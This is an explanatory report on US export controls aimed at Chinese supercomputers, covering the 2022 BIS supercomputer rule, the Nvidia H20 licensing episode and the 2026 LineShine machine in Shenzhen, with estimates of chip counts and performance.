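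Ordinary submissions declined more gradually. China had 228 systems on the TOP500 list in November 2019, more than any other country, and 104 in November 2023. By about 2023 it was submitting almost no new systems. Old machines stay on the list until faster ones displace them, so a country's count falls slowly after it stops submitting. In November 2026 China had 18 systems and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua.

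Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500 list, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit their results. He believes the aim was to avoid American attention. His account is second-hand, and the Chinese government has not published such an order, but the account fits the 2015 listing, which BIS justified by pointing to Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, both of which had held first place. American officials can also learn from a TOP500 entry which processors a machine uses, and therefore which suppliers they could cut off.

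The listings cannot fully explain the withdrawal if it began in 2018 or early 2019, before BIS had listed Sugon or Jiangnan. But trade relations were already deteriorating, and the 2015 listing was a clear enough warning.

### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

The best evidence for the supercomputers missing from the TOP500 comes from Chinese scientists who used them. To compete for the Gordon Bell Prize, researchers have to describe how fast their program ran and on what hardware, so their papers can reveal a computer that its owners never submitted to the list.

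The winning paper in 2021, by Yong Liu and colleagues, described a simulation of a quantum computer on a "new Sunway supercomputer", now usually called OceanLight. The program ran on 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, or about 41.9 million cores in total. It sustained 1.2 exaflops in single precision, which uses 32-bit numbers, and 4.4 exaflops when the team mixed in shorter numbers.

Those speeds are not comparable with a TOP500 result, which requires double precision, but the processor count allows a rough comparison. Each chip, a successor to the one in TaihuLight, has a double-precision peak of about 14 teraflops, so 107,520 of them have a combined peak of about 1.5 exaflops. If OceanLight reached the same share of its peak on Linpack as TaihuLight did, about 74%, it would score roughly 1.1 exaflops.

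That estimate is close to a figure that The Next Platform published in October 2021. Its sources put OceanLight's Linpack speed at 1.05 exaflops in a March 2021 test, a month before BIS listed the Wuxi center and the ShenWei chip designers. The TOP500 leader at the time, Fugaku in Japan, reached 0.44 exaflops. Frontier, in the United States, became the first officially ranked exascale machine in 2022.

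Tianhe-3, NUDT's successor to Tianhe-2A, is less well documented, though its existence is well supported. Tom's Hardware reports that it too became known through Gordon Bell papers, and The Next Platform's sources described its performance as similar to OceanLight's. They also said it used a Phytium processor and an accelerator from the Matrix family, which NUDT had developed for Tianhe-2A. The evidence for its Linpack speed comes mainly from those unnamed sources.

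## The 2022 rules on supercomputer use, and the machine built after them

By 2022, the Entity List covered all three lines of Chinese supercomputers. But an unlisted company could still buy ordinary American server chips for a supercomputer, and a factory in Taiwan could probably still make processors for a listed designer. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that restricted both.

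Most of the rule concerned AI chips and the equipment for making chips. The supercomputer provisions took effect on October 21. They consist of a definition of "supercomputer", a license requirement that depends on how the buyer will use the goods, an extension of that requirement to goods made abroad, and a footnote that widened 28 existing listings. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

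### What counts as a supercomputer

BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 petaflops in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Because the test uses peak speed, a seller can calculate that speed from the parts list before anyone builds the machine.

The volume equals that of 400 racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high, covering 6,400 square feet of floor. It can include the empty space between racks and extend over adjacent stories. Tianhe-2, which prompted the first listing, would have fallen well short of the speed threshold at 54.9 petaflops. Sunway TaihuLight exceeds it at 125.4 petaflops.

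LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the TOP500 since June 2026, shows how little modern hardware it takes to reach the threshold. According to Dongarra, one of its cabinets holds 256 nodes with a double-precision peak of 120.6 teraflops each:

- One cabinet has a peak of 256 × 120.6 teraflops, or about 30.9 petaflops.
- Three cabinets reach 92.6 petaflops, just under the line.
- Four cabinets reach 123.5 petaflops and count as a supercomputer.

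The whole machine has about 90 cabinets and a peak performance 27 times the threshold. It occupies 333 square meters (roughly 3,600 square feet), a little over half the floor area in BIS's example.

### The end-use control

Section 744.23 of the EAR requires a license to supply certain chips and computers when the seller has "knowledge" that they will go into a supercomputer in China, even if the buyer isn't on any list. It would therefore cover chips sold to a company like Nettrix, which former Sugon executives founded, for a large enough machine.

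The end-use control covers fewer goods than a listing does, because it applies only to specified categories of chips, computers and components. These include ordinary server processors that most Chinese businesses could buy freely. They exclude the most powerful AI chips, which the same 2022 rule put in a new category that requires a license for any buyer in China.

The control covers every stage from a machine's development to its repair. A supplier needs a license even to replace a broken chip that a Chinese center bought lawfully before 2022, because no license exceptions apply. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. It expected only five more applications a year from the supercomputer provisions, compared with 1,600 from the new AI chip controls, so it probably assumed that most sellers would stop supplying these centers.

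*The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the EAR's definition of "knowledge." The definition includes awareness that something is highly probable, and investigators may infer that awareness from a seller's willful avoidance of the facts. A company therefore can't protect itself by not asking. BIS advises companies that sell through a distributor to find out who the final user is or to get a written undertaking that the distributor will check.

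BIS can also notify a company that sales to a particular buyer need a license because of an "unacceptable risk" of supercomputer use. Companies that receive no such notice must still obey the rule.

### Chips made abroad, and footnote 4

The foreign direct product rule for supercomputers extends the end-use control to goods made outside the United States. It applies to a chip only if the chip meets the same kind of test for American technology as in earlier versions of the rule and, again, the seller knows it is for a supercomputer in China. A Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment therefore needs a license to supply processors for such a machine, even if an unlisted Chinese company designed them.

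Footnote 4 applies to named organizations rather than to particular uses. BIS attached it to 28 organizations already on the Entity List. Sixteen were the supercomputer builders, chip companies and centers listed in 2015, 2019 and 2021, and the others included universities and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. Foreign-made chips that meet a similar test for American technology need a license if they are going to any of the 28, regardless of the size of the computer. The requirement also covers parts for equipment that one of the 28 has ordered, such as Korean memory for a server that an unlisted company is building for the Shenzhen center.

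BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, so conventional controls would not effectively limit the American contribution.

The table shows whether each measure, taken alone, would require a license for each of four sales, assuming that the Taiwanese factory uses American equipment and that the sellers know where the goods are going.

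| Sale | Ordinary listing | Supercomputer rules | Footnote 4 listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American keyboards for the Shenzhen center | Yes | No | Yes |
| American server processors for an unlisted company's 150-petaflop machine | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese-designed processors made in Taiwan, for the same machine | No | Yes | No |
| The same Taiwanese-made processors, for a small server at the Shenzhen center | Usually no | No | Yes |

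The revised entries also moved the centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin from case-by-case review, which had applied since 2015, to a presumption of denial. BIS discussed only the footnote when it explained the new entries. It had also not discussed the same change for NUDT in 2019.

### How many H20 chips make a supercomputer

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, to stay below the limits on advanced chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its peak as 44 teraflops in single precision and 1 teraflop in double precision. At those rates, reaching 100 petaflops in double precision would take 100,000 chips, and reaching 200 petaflops in single precision would take 4,546.

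The Institute for Progress calculated a lower number, about 2,700. It used the chip's speed of 74 teraflops in TF32, an Nvidia format that rounds 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. BIS's definition refers to single precision, so 4,546 is the safer figure.

A system of either 2,703 or 4,546 chips would fit easily within the permitted volume. The institute estimated that 2,703 chips, in 338 servers and 85 racks, would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. The same layout with 4,546 chips would take up about 26,000 cubic feet. At the reported price of roughly $12,000 each, 4,546 chips would cost about $55 million.

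That is a modest AI data center. The American company xAI had 200,000 AI chips in its Colossus data center by April 2025. A rule that BIS justified partly by weapons simulation therefore also applies to a medium-sized cluster for training AI models, even one that may be almost useless for double-precision work. It is less clear whether the rule applies to servers that answer separate users' requests. BIS describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" cores, and such servers may not form a single system.

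The institute used the threshold to argue that a pending order was probably illegal. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. To avoid building a supercomputer, they would have had to divide the chips among nearly 500 clusters. With the corrected threshold of 4,546 chips, they would still have needed almost 300, so the argument still holds.

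The institute's evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule is weaker. The institute calculated that training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, which it considered implausibly long. Under the higher threshold, Tencent could have done the work legally in roughly two to five months. In addition, the public instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training.

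### Later use of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rule in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which extended the supercomputer control beyond China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo (Group D:5, which includes China). BIS also defended imposing the 2022 controls almost immediately, writing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

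The most consequential use came in April 2025. The government told Nvidia on April 9 that H20 exports to China needed a license, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia reported that the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

This ground closely matches the power in section 744.23 to notify a company of an unacceptable risk. It is not a finding that Nvidia or its customers had broken the rule, although the Institute for Progress later described it as confirming a violation. The license requirement applied to the whole Chinese market, even to a purchase of a hundred H20s, so in practice the government had turned a control on large machines into a control on a particular chip.

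Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). In July 2025, however, the government told the company that it would grant licenses. By late August an Nvidia executive was promoting the economic benefit of "every licensed sale" (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 BIS also began reviewing license applications for some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case.

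These reversals made it easier to get a license for AI chips but did not repeal the supercomputer control. The main rule of November 2026, which concerns remote access, also left that control in place. The control covers machines in China and other embargoed destinations, but a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if the seller knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company. BIS put this requirement in a new section, 744.24, and its summary of the rule lists no change to the supercomputer provisions.

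### LineShine

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced the new leader on June 23, 2026. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, ahead of the American machine El Capitan at 1.809, and it kept first place in November. It is at the national supercomputing center in Shenzhen, which BIS listed in 2021. Hardware development began in 2023, according to Dongarra, so by then the center was already subject to both the listing and footnote 4.

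LineShine has no graphics processors or separate accelerators. Each node has two LX2 processors, general-purpose chips with 304 cores each. Every core contains a unit for multiplying matrices and can complete 128 double-precision operations per cycle, eight times as many as a core of NUDT's Matrix-2000. At 1.55 billion cycles per second, each processor peaks at 60.3 teraflops.

The Linpack run solved a system of about 37.6 million equations, which takes four and a half hours at the reported speed. LineShine reached 80% of its peak speed and drew 42.2 megawatts. El Capitan is somewhat more efficient, at 60.9 billion operations per second per watt compared with LineShine's 52.1.

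LineShine also leads on HPCG, the benchmark that exposed TaihuLight's slow memory. It reached 22.0 petaflops, or 0.8% of its peak, compared with 0.3% for TaihuLight. Researchers have used LineShine for work including a global climate model with a one-kilometer grid and a simulation of airflow around an entire aircraft. Six projects that ran on it are finalists for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, three of them for the climate prize.

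The builders have not disclosed who made the LX2 or by what process. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* attributes the processor's design to Huawei, but neither TOP500 nor Dongarra names a designer. LineShine's software includes a Huawei mathematical library, which is consistent with that attribution but does not prove it.

It is also unclear whether LineShine replaced a Sugon machine once planned for the site. Sugon had supplied the center's earlier Nebulae, but Dongarra's report on LineShine doesn't mention the company. If the center dropped a Sugon design, the 2019 listing would be a likely reason, because Sugon relied heavily on American technology.

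### Does LineShine show that the controls failed?

Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, published before the June ranking, took one side of the dispute: "LineShine proves export controls didn't stop China's HPC [high-performance computing] ambitions." This is hard to deny for scientific simulation. BIS had justified the listings by citing weapons simulation, which depends largely on double precision, and a listed center now has the fastest double-precision machine on the TOP500.

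The first reply is about AI, which mostly uses lower-precision numbers. On a version of Linpack that allows them, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast as it did on ordinary Linpack, while El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast. LineShine has no AI-specific chips, which get much of their speed from lower-precision numbers.

Private AI clusters are also larger, and most never appear on the TOP500. LineShine's peak with 16-bit numbers is about 10.9 exaflops, equal to some 74,000 H20s. The H20s that the three Chinese companies had ordered by April 2025 would have provided about 18 times that. Colossus had 200,000 chips, most of them faster at training than H20s. Even at the H20's speed, they would have provided nearly three times LineShine's peak. LineShine is therefore poor evidence that China can do without American AI chips.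 However, this comparison does not show that the controls achieved their original aim of limiting weapons simulation.

Another reply is that the machine may not be entirely Chinese. Jon Peddie Research described its chips as entirely domestic, but that is hard to establish without knowing which factory made them. LineShine needed about 91,000 processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies. Those dies were for AI chips, and there is no evidence that TSMC made the LX2, but the case shows that an order of LineShine's size could escape notice.

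The published specifications also don't show whether the memory is foreign or Chinese. Each LX2 carries 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to a processor very quickly. The United States restricted exports of this memory to all of China in December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The plan had leaked almost six months earlier, and the Institute for Progress says that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. LineShine needed only about as much memory as 15,000 H20s contain, so its builders could have used foreign memory bought before the restriction, or they could have used Chinese memory.

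Even a Chinese factory might have used American equipment to make the processors. If so, the footnote 4 rule would have required a US license to deliver them to the Shenzhen center, although they never left China. BIS would have had little means of enforcing that requirement.

The controls may still have slowed China down, but this cannot be determined from the speeds alone. Linpack performance rose about elevenfold from TaihuLight in 2016 to the unofficial figure for OceanLight in 2021, then only doubled by LineShine in 2026. Progress at the top also slowed in the United States, where builders faced no such controls. In June 2026, El Capitan was only about a third faster than Frontier, which had reached exascale in 2022.
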